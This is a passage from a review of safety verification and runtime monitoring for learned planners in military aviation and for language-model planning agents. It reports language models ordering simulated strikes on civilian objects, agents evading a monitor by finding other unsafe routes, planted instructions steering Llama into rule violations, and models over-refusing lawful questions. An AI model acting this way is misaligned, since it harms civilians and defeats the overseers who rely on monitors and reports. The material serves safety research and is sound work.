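*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies by far the largest systems, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic model with 1,000. These systems are monotone, which means that larger starting values never lead to smaller values later. For example, having more cars on a road now never leads to fewer later. The method also requires that any state with larger values than an unsafe state be unsafe too. Under these two conditions, the verifier only has to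 check points along a boundary. Closed airspace doesn't meet the second condition, since (2,2) is forbidden but (3,2), further east, is allowed. The result is impressive for traffic and power grids, but we can infer little from it about route planning.

### Policies that choose at random

Some learned policies assign probabilities to actions, such as 98% to moving east and 2% to moving north, and pick one at random using those probabilities. Such a policy may fail the property "never enters the closed cell" even if it almost never enters the cell, so it is more useful to calculate how likely a violation is.

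*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives bounds on the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. The tool it describes splits the states into regions and computes the lowest and highest probability with which the network picks each action anywhere in a region. It uses these to build an abstraction in which each transition has a range of probabilities, then follows the regions for k steps to calculate the bounds.

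Suppose a move north in one region enters closed airspace, and the network picks north with probability between 1% and 2%. If the aircraft makes three decisions there, the chance of a violation lies between 1 − 0.99³, about 3.0%, and 1 − 0.98³, about 5.9%. If the commander's limit is 5%, these bounds neither prove nor refute compliance, so the tool must split the region and compute tighter ranges.

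*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) avoids encoding the network as constraints, so its method works with any network design as long as the policy has no memory, but the method requires a model with explicit states and probabilities.

### Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

The proofs about ACAS Xu described earlier concern single pieces of advice. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) extends verification to a whole encounter between two aircraft. The networks it studies give climb and descend advice, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units. A verifier divides the possible situations into cells and determines which advice the network could give anywhere in each cell. The method then assumes the network always gives the worst of that advice and computes the highest probability of a near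 mid-air collision. This probability depends on a model of how pilots and intruding aircraft behave.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does much of its research for the US military, worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to identify the geometric configurations in which a piece of ACAS X advice is safe. They proved the result with a theorem prover, then compared it with the system's actual advice and found cases where the two conflicted.

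Daniel Genin, Aurora Schmidt and colleagues at APL later applied similar reasoning to a neural network trained to avoid collisions in a simplified simulator. They identified the critical states, in which the controller must act to prevent a collision, and divided them into small regions. A solver then searched each region for a state in which the network makes an unsafe choice. This reduces a question about the whole flight to many questions about single decisions. They proved some regions safe, marked the rest as potentially unsafe, and found actual collisions in 90% of the marked regions. The approach requires describing the critical states in advance, which is much easier for two aircraft than for a battle.

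### Hidden information, teammates and opponents

Nearly all of these proofs assume that the policy receives the true state. If the supply aircraft's position reading can be off by one cell in any direction, the policy may receive up to five readings at the same true position. The verifier must then check up to five decisions for each state instead of one, and the proof holds only while the error stays within one cell.

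A planner with incomplete information usually also needs memory, for example of where it last saw an air-defence radar, and each remembered fact multiplies the number of possible states. In a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, the verifier should consider only memory contents that some real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard methods cannot separate these from impossible ones. They therefore include both, which causes false alarms.

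Verifying several learned planners together takes more computation than verifying one, as with hand-programmed planners, because the number of combined states multiplies with each planner added. Verifying each planner separately takes less computation and is enough when only one planner can cause a violation, such as by entering a closed cell. Separate checks are not enough for a rule about separation, because two aircraft can each follow a permitted route to (3,1) and collide there. Marzari and colleagues describe it as an open question when separate proofs are enough to guarantee a team's safety.

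If the model assigns a probability to each enemy action, the result holds only for an enemy who follows those probabilities, which an adaptive enemy will not do. The alternative is to let the enemy take any action on a list at any step and prove safety against all of them. Predicate abstraction already treats uncertain outcomes this way. A proof against every listed action has military value because it holds even if the enemy has stolen and studied a copy of the network.

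This kind of proof takes more computation, since three possible enemy actions at each of ten steps allow 59,049 sequences. The property is also more likely to be false, in which case the proof fails. Suppose the enemy can close one extra cell during the flight. An aircraft at (3,0) with 3 units of fuel satisfies the fuel rule, but if (2,0) closes, the shortest way home takes five moves. The aircraft would need to have two more units in reserve at that point, which shortens its range. If the enemy could close any number of cells, no reserve would be enough. The proof therefore has to assume a limit on what the enemy can do, and that assumption rests on an intelligence estimate.

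## How can an unproven planner be kept within proven limits?

Whole-mission proofs work only for small networks in simple models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcing limits during operation wherever complete verification is infeasible. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a checked monitor overrides an unproven planner that is about to break a limit. The proof needs to cover only the monitor and whatever takes over from the planner, so it stays valid when a developer retrains or replaces the planner.

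### The Simplex design

Most runtime assurance follows the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an unproven planner that usually performs well and a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

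The monitor has to act before the vehicle enters the losing set, from which a violation is unavoidable. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the monitor therefore keeps the vehicle within a set of states from which the backup can always reach safety without breaking a limit on the way.

Before each step, the monitor predicts the state that the planner's action would produce. If that state is in the set, the monitor allows the action. If not, the backup acts instead, and it can still reach safety because the vehicle's current state is in the set. Being in the set is therefore an inductive invariant, whatever the planner does.

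For the supply aircraft, the set contains the states in open cells with f ≥ x + y, and the backup flies home through open cells. If the learned network orders a move north from (2,1) into the closed cell, the monitor rejects the order and sends the aircraft west. At (3,1) with 4 units of fuel, it also rejects a move east, which would leave the aircraft five moves from base with 3 units. The proof for the hand-programmed planner now covers any installed network.

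The aircraft may still fail to deliver anything. If the monitor returns control after one move, the network may repeatedly fly back to (2,1) and order the same move north until the fuel rule forces the aircraft home. Some designs avoid this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as landing.

On the grid, a formula describes the permitted set. Finding one for a complicated vehicle may be impractical, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks that it ends in a safe state, such as a hover. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. An advantage of simulation is that the backup need not be proven, because the monitor can store the last escape route that passed its check and follow it if the backup fails to find a new one.

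### When to start braking

Suppose a multirotor flies at 20 m/s towards the boundary of closed airspace. Its backup controller brakes at 4 m/s², and 0.5 s pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The aircraft covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 60 m before the boundary.

If jamming makes the aircraft's position uncertain by 15 m, the aircraft may be 15 m closer to the boundary than it appears, so the monitor must switch when the estimated distance is 75 m. If the monitor checks only every 0.1 s, the threshold must be another 2 m from the boundary, because the aircraft may cross it just after a check.

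Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s the aircraft needs only 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m to stop, so a planner that slows down in advance can work much closer to the boundary before the monitor intervenes.

### Shields: a game against the environment

A shield blocks or replaces actions that would violate a specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield automatically from a safety property in temporal logic. They treat the mission as a game in which the environment moves, the planner responds, and the planner loses if the run ever violates the property. The winning region is the set of states from which the planner can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the game in this region.

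To find the winning region for the supply aircraft's fuel, the computer starts with the 23 losing states in which the aircraft is away from base with an empty tank. It then repeatedly adds every state from which all moves lead to a losing state or the closed cell. The first round adds 21 states, in which the aircraft has one unit of fuel and is at least two moves from base. After seven rounds, the computer has found all 96 losing states, and the other 168 form the winning region, without anyone having to work out the rule f ≥ x + y.

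The method becomes more useful when the environment can act. Suppose the enemy may close one extra cell at any time, except the base or the aircraft's current cell. At (3,1) with 4 units, the fuel rule permits a move west or south, but the shield permits only west. Moving south would put the aircraft at (3,0) with 3 units, where closing (2,0) would strand it, as described earlier. If it goes west through (2,1) and (1,1), it has two routes home of the same length from each of those cells.

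Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the planner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. Either way, the shield also works during training. It enforces temporal logic, so it can handle rules about order and permission, such as "drop only within six steps of approval". The guarantee depends on a finite model that includes everything the environment can do. If an enemy can close two cells, which the model above does not allow, the shield may steer the aircraft into a trap.

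### Barrier-function filters

Shields suit short lists of actions. For continuous commands, such as an acceleration, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is at least 0 in the permitted states. (The barrier certificate B described earlier has the opposite sign.) While a certificate shows that one particular policy is safe, a control barrier function requires only that some available command keeps h from becoming negative. A filter then changes the planner's command as little as possible while keeping h from falling faster than αh, where α is a positive number that the designer chooses.

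For the multirotor, ignoring the delay, h = D − v²/8, where D is the distance to the boundary in metres and v²/8 is the braking distance. With α set to 1 per second, the filter lets an aircraft flying at 20 m/s, 70 m from the boundary, hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, the aircraft must brake at 2 m/s² or harder at 60 m, and at the full 4 m/s² at 50 m. A Simplex switch would do nothing until 50 m and then brake fully, so the filter interferes sooner but more gently.

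The main difficulty is finding a suitable h, because every permitted state must have a safe command that the engines and control surfaces can carry out. A neural network trained to serve as h needs separate verification, just as a learned barrier certificate does. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that without this verification, the filter gives no guarantee of correctness.

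### Monitors derived from proofs

All these calculations assume that the vehicle moves as its model predicts. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes monitors that also check this assumption. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical motion.) An engineer first writes the vehicle's control choices and equations of motion as one program and proves it safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The ModelPlex method then converts the proved statement into arithmetic that the vehicle can evaluate as it moves, and proves the conversion correct.

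Their example is a car approaching an obstacle. The car may accelerate only if it could do so for its whole reaction time T, under the worst disturbance, and still stop. If A is the acceleration, B the braking and d the largest disturbance, the distance to the obstacle must exceed

vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d)).

If the planner can accelerate the multirotor at 2 m/s² during the delay and the wind can add 1 m/s² throughout, the formula gives about 87 m instead of 60 m. If the wind can push as hard as the aircraft brakes, no distance is enough to guarantee a stop.

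The controller monitor uses this condition to check the planner's choices. A separate model monitor compares the observed motion with the equations. With braking of 4 m/s² and a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² either way, the multirotor should lose between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s in half a second. If it loses only 1 m/s, perhaps because of a damaged rotor, the proof no longer applies.

It is less clear what the vehicle should do next. In Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, the planner may then take any action, and the reward encourages it to return to conditions that the model describes. The planner returned quickly in experiments, but nothing guarantees that it will. Switching to a backup may be no safer, because the proof of the backup usually relies on the same equations.

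| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The backup can always reach safety | A backup manoeuvre and a model that predicts it |
| Shield | Every run satisfies a temporal-logic safety property | A finite model that includes everything the environment can do |
| Barrier filter | The vehicle stays in a permitted set, with small changes to commands | Equations of motion and a set in which a safe command always exists |
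| Proof-derived monitor | The proved property holds while the motion matches the model | Equations with bounds on disturbances, and a completed proof |

None of the four requires knowledge of how the planner works. The categories overlap. For example, a Simplex switch can use a barrier function that determines when it acts.

### Ground avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on human pilots since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, predicts an F-16's recovery path and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

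Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make that happen. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

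### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried similar ideas on machines with learned components. The agency's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the programme's first phase. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small test aircraft that used machine learning to taxi along an airfield. When an obstacle appeared, a monitor triggered a manoeuvre around it. When the researchers obscured the camera feed, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. In a Collins demonstration on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the monitor intervenes to keep the aircraft safe when the learned component has a simulated defect.

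HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre field-tested a monitor on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle that had to follow a planned path around obstacles. The monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from a mathematical model that had computer-checked proofs of safety. A learned component sorted laser-scanner points into "ground" and "not ground", and DARPA says the researchers verified this component's mathematical correctness properties.

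The demonstrations show that such monitors can run on real vehicles and respond to the faults their designers chose. DARPA's announcement does not report the number of runs, missed detections or false alarms, so readers cannot estimate from it how often the monitors would miss a fault. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, left better hazard coverage and robustness to changing environments for the second phase.

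### Flight tests with a hostile pilot

The newest flight results come from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Air Force Test Pilot School helped test a filter called Guardrails over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the unproven planner and deliberately tried to break the limits.

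Guardrails continuously simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to work out how close the jet is to the edge of its permitted set. It then blends the backup command, with weight λ, with the pilot's command, with weight 1 − λ. The value of λ rises from almost 0 far from the edge to 1 at the edge. This takes less computation than finding the safe command closest to the pilot's.

In one test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed towards the ceiling and then the floor but did not cross either limit. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a geofence, a boundary on the map, while the jet kept flying parallel to it. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit of 4 g, and one of them lasted ten minutes.

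Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the commanded load, but the jet's response was more complicated than assumed by the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude floor as control passed between pilot and backup. An earlier version of Guardrails stopped a quadrotor at a geofence from over 100 km/h.

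Even if the 14 test points were a random sample, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The pilot's attacks make the evidence more convincing than 14 routine flights would, but a pilot who pushes at the limits explores different situations from a learned planner. No learned planner took part in these tests, though DARPA (2026) has since reported that an AI agent is flying a converted F-16 under human supervision.

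### Missions without a safe fallback

A multirotor can hover and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but neither manoeuvre is safe for long over enemy air defences, and both end when the fuel or battery runs out. If no state meets the switching condition, a monitor has nothing to enforce. The commander can sometimes shrink the mission until the condition holds. For example, the supply aircraft's monitor would turn it back after five moves on the way to (4,4), so the staff would have to choose a closer drop point or provide more fuel.

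A state that is safe for the vehicle may be dangerous for others. Boeing's test aircraft stopped when its camera failed, which is sensible on an empty taxiway but not on a runway where another aircraft is landing. Software that drafts plans has an easy fallback before approval, because staff can discard the draft, but once units have moved, cancelling the plan may strand them. Language-model agents are even harder to keep within limits, because their monitors must check text as well as motion.

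### Conflicting limits

A planner may be able to keep either of two limits but not both. Suppose the enemy closes both (2,1) and (3,0) while the supply aircraft is at (3,1) with 4 units of fuel. The aircraft must either enter a closed cell or run out of fuel. A monitor can choose between these only by following a ranking of the limits that people have given it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an architecture that has a separate monitor for each hazard and deals with the most urgent hazard first. If a jet is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, it avoids the ground and may then cross the fence. A single monitor that considers both hazards might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but such a monitor takes more time and money to build.

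Safety limits can still conflict when barrier functions enforce them. An aircraft close to stalling can gain speed by diving, but not near the altitude floor, where it has no height to lose. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) combines limits on stalling, excessive speed and low altitude by taking the smallest of several functions. It also gives conditions under which the result is still a valid barrier, since this is not guaranteed.

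Limits can also conflict partially, when tightening one makes another harder to meet. For a level turn at 200 m/s, the equations that Singletary and colleagues use give a radius of 1.1 km at 3.9 g and 2.4 km at 2 g. If the load limit were lowered from 4 g to 2 g, a jet flying straight at a geofence would have to start its turn about 1.3 km earlier.

### Faulty state estimates

The 75-metre switching distance is enough only if the position error stays within 15 m. An enemy who transmits false satellite-navigation signals can make the error much larger. If the planner and the monitor use the same receiver, both act on the same wrong position. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that duplicate learned components can share faults, so it favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a laser scanner.

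A model monitor would detect a 100 m jump in the reported position. A false drift of half a metre per second could look like the effect of wind, and it would use up the 15-metre margin in 30 seconds.

Auto GCAS checks its inputs and does not act if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is reasonable with a conscious pilot on board, but on an unmanned aircraft it would leave the unproven planner in sole control just when the planner's own inputs may be wrong.

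### Planners that lean on the backup

A planner that trains with a monitor may never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. For each set-up they trained ten agents from different random starting points, then tested each agent 100 times with the monitor on and off. These are some of the results for agents that trained with a Simplex monitor:

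| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence was partly due to chance, since it varied between agents that differed only in their random starting point. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that learned controllers relied on a monitor. Without the monitor and its penalty, one measure of position error doubled for a cart balancing a pole and tripled for a quadrotor.

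A planner that depends on its monitor is still safe as long as the monitor works. But it spends more of the mission close to the limits, where a wrong position estimate or a gust does the most harm, and it becomes dangerous if the monitor shuts itself off. Developers can detect dependence by testing the planner in simulation with the monitor off. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the agents that performed most consistently well had trained without a monitor and were penalized for each violation. Agents trained this way have to violate the limits to learn them, so this training is practical only in a simulator.

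## What can be guaranteed about language models that draft military plans?

Thunderforge is a prototype programme that puts language-model agents into military planning staffs. The Defense Innovation Unit, a US agency that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, runs the programme and awarded the work in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes how the agents are to process large volumes of operational data, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action under human oversight. The Indo-Pacific and European commands are the first users.

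Nobody can currently prove that the language model inside a military planning system is safe. A proof about a network needs a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, but there is no formula for "every order a staff might write" or "every text that describes a lawful plan". Size is also an obstacle. The best verifiers already fail on many problems for transformers with under 100,000 parameters, and even a small language model has billions. A proof would also soon be out of date because, as Kekatos and colleagues point out, armed forces buy these models as components and vendors update them on their own schedule.

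The buyer controls the interface between the model and everything it can affect, so engineers check the model's plan, each action before it takes effect, or both.

### What models choose without a monitor

Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, with language models playing the nations involved and choosing actions over many turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, with no special military training. All three ordered attacks on civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The choice of model made a large difference, with LLaMA 3.1 ordering an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordering 0.90.

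The models' strikes also became more harmful as a crisis went on. On a scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average strike scored 16.5 in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed this increase. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a model adapted for military use would behave, and newer models have since replaced all three.

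Another test suggests that the models did know the law. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. Average scores ran from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 95.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1%, yet models of the same names chose civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations.

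The questions are easier than the decisions they concern. One is about what limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is "not excessive" and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can pick this option without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, and nobody has managed to write that decision as a formula.

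A few models also refused to answer some lawful questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters. Johns and colleagues count this as a failure too. Refusals were rare but tended to involve questions with serious consequences, such as when a unit may fire.

### Translating a plan for a model checker

Suppose a language model proposes this plan for the supply aircraft: "Fly three cells east and one north, drop the load, and return the same way." A translator turns the text into a small model with variables for position, fuel, whether the load has been dropped, and the stage of the plan, which keeps the steps in order. The translator also writes the requirements as formulas, such as "eventually the load is dropped and the aircraft is at base". A model checker then checks whether the model satisfies the formulas.

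The weak point is the translation. If it leaves out the fuel burned by each move, the aircraft in the model always has 10 units, and a 16-move round trip to (4,4) would pass the fuel rule. The proof would be correct for the model but wouldn't apply to the real aircraft.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate each plan into a formal version and its goal into a formula. The model checker NuSMV then checked the plan against the formula. The plans came from a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles with known answers, and each model was given one worked example. For comparison, the same models judged the plans directly.

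| Model | Method | No usable output | Correct verdicts among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

If unusable outputs count as failures, GPT-5's translations gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans. Most of the wrong verdicts rejected valid plans, which is the safer kind of error. Of the plans that passed, 99.4% were valid.

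Direct judgement was more accurate than translation for both models and, with GPT-5, took about a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues prefer translation because direct judgement provides no proof. But their proof covers only the translated plan, and in some cases GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully matching the original plan's meaning. The same model also translates both the plan and its goal, so a single misreading can affect both.

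A faulty translation of a valid plan may still pass verification, so a correct verdict can hide translation errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark that checks the meaning of translations. In that benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the results were semantically correct. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Ramani and colleagues, who used different tasks and models, but together they suggest that a correct verdict alone is weak evidence of a faithful translation.

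Much of this risk is avoidable. The map, the fuel consumption and the closed cells are the same for every plan, so an engineer can write that part of the formal model once and have others check it. The language model then only has to supply a list of moves in a fixed format, which an ordinary program can read.

### SOTERIA

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts formal rules from an organisation's written policy. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the rules and adding missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules in total. The planning model then writes each plan directly in a formal language.

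A SOTERIA plan is a graph of stages. A link from one stage to the next may call a software tool and may carry a condition. For the supply aircraft, one stage would look up the staff's approval. One link from there, open only if the answer is yes, would lead to take-off, and another would end the plan. Before any tool runs, the prover Dafny checks three things:

- Every call meets the tool's stated requirements, such as a valid cell for the drop.
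- The plan can never reach a stage from which no link is open.
- Every path through the plan obeys every rule.

A plan that omitted the approval lookup would fail the last check, and the error message would go back to the planning model, which gets up to eight retries. In one test, ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures raised the share of planning rounds that produced a verified plan from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

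The language model that carries out the plan may still depart from it, so SOTERIA also has a monitor that checks each call against the rules and blocks violations. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the plan to find a permitted next step.

This last feature addresses a known weakness of monitors. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims.

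He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 civilian tasks: 50 in airline bookings, 114 in retail and 43 in file handling and other office work. With four language models, it never broke a written rule, while no competing method kept more than 93% of its tasks free of violations. It also completed more tasks without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, it did so on 88.0% of the airline tasks, against 56.0% for the best alternative, on 90.4% against 46.5% in retail, and on only 18.6% against 11.6% in office work.

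Part of the gain came from agents no longer giving up. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without SOTERIA looked up everything it needed for an exchange but then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that included the next step, it completed the exchange.

Almost all of the drop in violations came from the monitor rather than the proof. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations and verified plans to 10. Adding sub-plans gave 12, and adding the monitor gave none. The plans seem to help more with finishing the task, but how much they help weaker models is uncertain. When He and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4-mini test five times with fewer retries, SOTERIA succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and a competing monitor without verified plans on 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. SOTERIA also cost about four times as much per airline task as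 running GPT-5.4-mini without safeguards.

The researchers counted zero violations using the same 98 rules that the monitor uses to block calls. If a rule was missing or wrong, the monitor would let the action through and the count would stay at zero. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found and corrected such mistakes. The proofs also assume that each tool works as described.

This method suits an airline's rules because a database records whether a passenger has already flown. It also suits military rules that can be checked against data, such as those on approvals, but SOTERIA cannot supply the definitions missing from rules that require judgement.

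SOTERIA can handle some obligations to act as well as prohibitions. It can prove that every successful path through a plan includes a required step, such as reading a file back after writing it. A staff could use this to prove that every evacuation plan includes delivery to a surgical facility, but not that the helicopter will arrive. If a required step never happens during execution, the monitor can report this only at the end.

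### Three monitors on an evacuation agent

Kekatos and colleagues divided a medical-evacuation order into spatial, temporal and textual rules, then used those rules to test a monitor on military tasks. Before the agent's call takes effect, their system applies it to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against all three kinds of rules. If the result breaks a rule, the system discards the copy, so the forbidden change never reaches the mission.

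They wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of calls for an evacuation agent. The attacks included sending a casualty's record to a forbidden partner, using permission that covered a different casualty, choosing a landing zone within range of a threat, and launching too late. They then wrote a matching set for a supply agent that routes convoys, books border crossings and keeps cargo manifests. Without monitors, every attack succeeded.

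| Monitors running | Attacks that succeeded, of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 (100%) |
| Any one of the three | 7 (78%) |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 (56%) |
| Temporal and textual | 4 (44%) |
| Spatial and textual | 3 (33%) |
| All three, with presumed violations sent to a person | 1 (11%) |
| All three, with presumed violations blocked | 0 |

None of these settings refused a legitimate sequence. A single monitor does poorly partly because the spatial and temporal monitors need facts from the textual one. Kekatos and colleagues also built a simpler guard that judged each call on its own. It missed six of the nine attacks and refused three of the nine legitimate sequences.

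The evacuation and supply results were identical, but the supply results are not independent confirmation because each supply attack copies the structure of an evacuation attack. With no successes in only nine attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 29.9% at 95% confidence.

The researchers therefore generated 400 cases for each domain by varying distances, terrain, timing, permissions and the wording of records. Together, the three monitors caught every attack and allowed every legitimate sequence. Used alone, each monitor missed between 71.4% and 85.4% of attacks, and the best pair missed 27.7%. The generated cases also exposed a bug that the hand-written ones had not. The system had been refusing all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel. The reported results come from the corrected version.

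To see whether the system would also work on calls that nobody had scripted, they connected a language model, Llama 3.2, in a version with 3 billion parameters. In some missions, they planted an instruction that pushed the model towards a violation. A final experiment replaced the language model with a simple program that tried to minimise evacuation time and knew nothing of the rules on sharing records. When the monitors refused a call, the program tried another facility or asked for the missing permission. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

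| Experiment | Measure | Without monitors | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated cases, 400 per domain | Attacks missed | Not applicable | 0% (0 to 1.8%) |
| Generated cases, 400 per domain | Legitimate sequences refused | Not applicable | 0% (0 to 2.0%) |
| Llama 3.2, 12 missions each, planted instruction | Missions with a violation | 50.0% (25.4 to 74.6%) | 0% (0 to 24.2%) |
| Simple program, 400 missions | Missions with a violation | 77.0% (72.6 to 80.9%) | 0% (0 to 1.0%) |
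| Simple program, 400 missions | Deliveries | 100% | 85.0% (81.2 to 88.2%) |

The fall from 77% to 0% is the most precise result, but it comes from the simple program. The evidence on language models is 12 missions per condition with one small model, Llama. Even without a planted instruction, Llama broke a rule in one of 12 unmonitored missions. The monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no planted instruction, so they interfered a good deal with an agent that was mostly behaving well. A larger model might need fewer refusals, or might find violations that Llama did not.

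The monitors refused at least one call in 308 of the 400 missions. The program recovered in 248 of these, typically after two extra calls. In the other 60, it abandoned the delivery because it could reach no facility that the rules allowed. A correctly working monitor had to block those deliveries, but a commander might reasonably prefer to share a record with an unauthorised partner than to delay an urgent casualty. The monitor cannot grant an exception, so the staff needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

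Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks against their own rules and concede that such a test favors the system. They drew the 400 cases from seven families built around the original attacks, so the confidence intervals, including the upper limit of 1.8%, do not cover other kinds of attack. The guarantee also holds only if every tool that can cause a restricted effect goes through the monitor.

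MonPoly, an established monitoring program, provides some outside support for the temporal rules. It found violations at the same six moments in the evacuation sequences as the researchers' code, and at no others. The spatial and textual monitors have not had a comparable check. Checking a call takes about five millionths of a second, so speed is not a concern.

### "Verification" by simulated battle

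Huang and colleagues use "verification" to mean simulated battles against an adaptive opponent. One side carries out the language model's plan exactly as written. The opponent uses predictions from a network whose training gave more weight to the most valuable vehicles. After several runs, their system, IFPV, reports the mission's success rate, its cost and how far the vehicles strayed from their planned paths.

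Simulation can test whether a plan works against an enemy who reacts, which a model checker for written rules cannot do. A route can obey every rule on airspace and fuel and still lead into an ambush. But a plan can also win every simulated battle by flying through closed airspace, unless someone has programmed the simulator to count that as a failure.

IFPV checks hard constraints before the battle, but the paper does not formally prove that plans satisfy them. A staff could sensibly use both a model checker to reject plans that break written rules and a simulated enemy to look for weaknesses in the rest.

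### A lawful plan built on a false report

All these methods assume the facts in the plan are true. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

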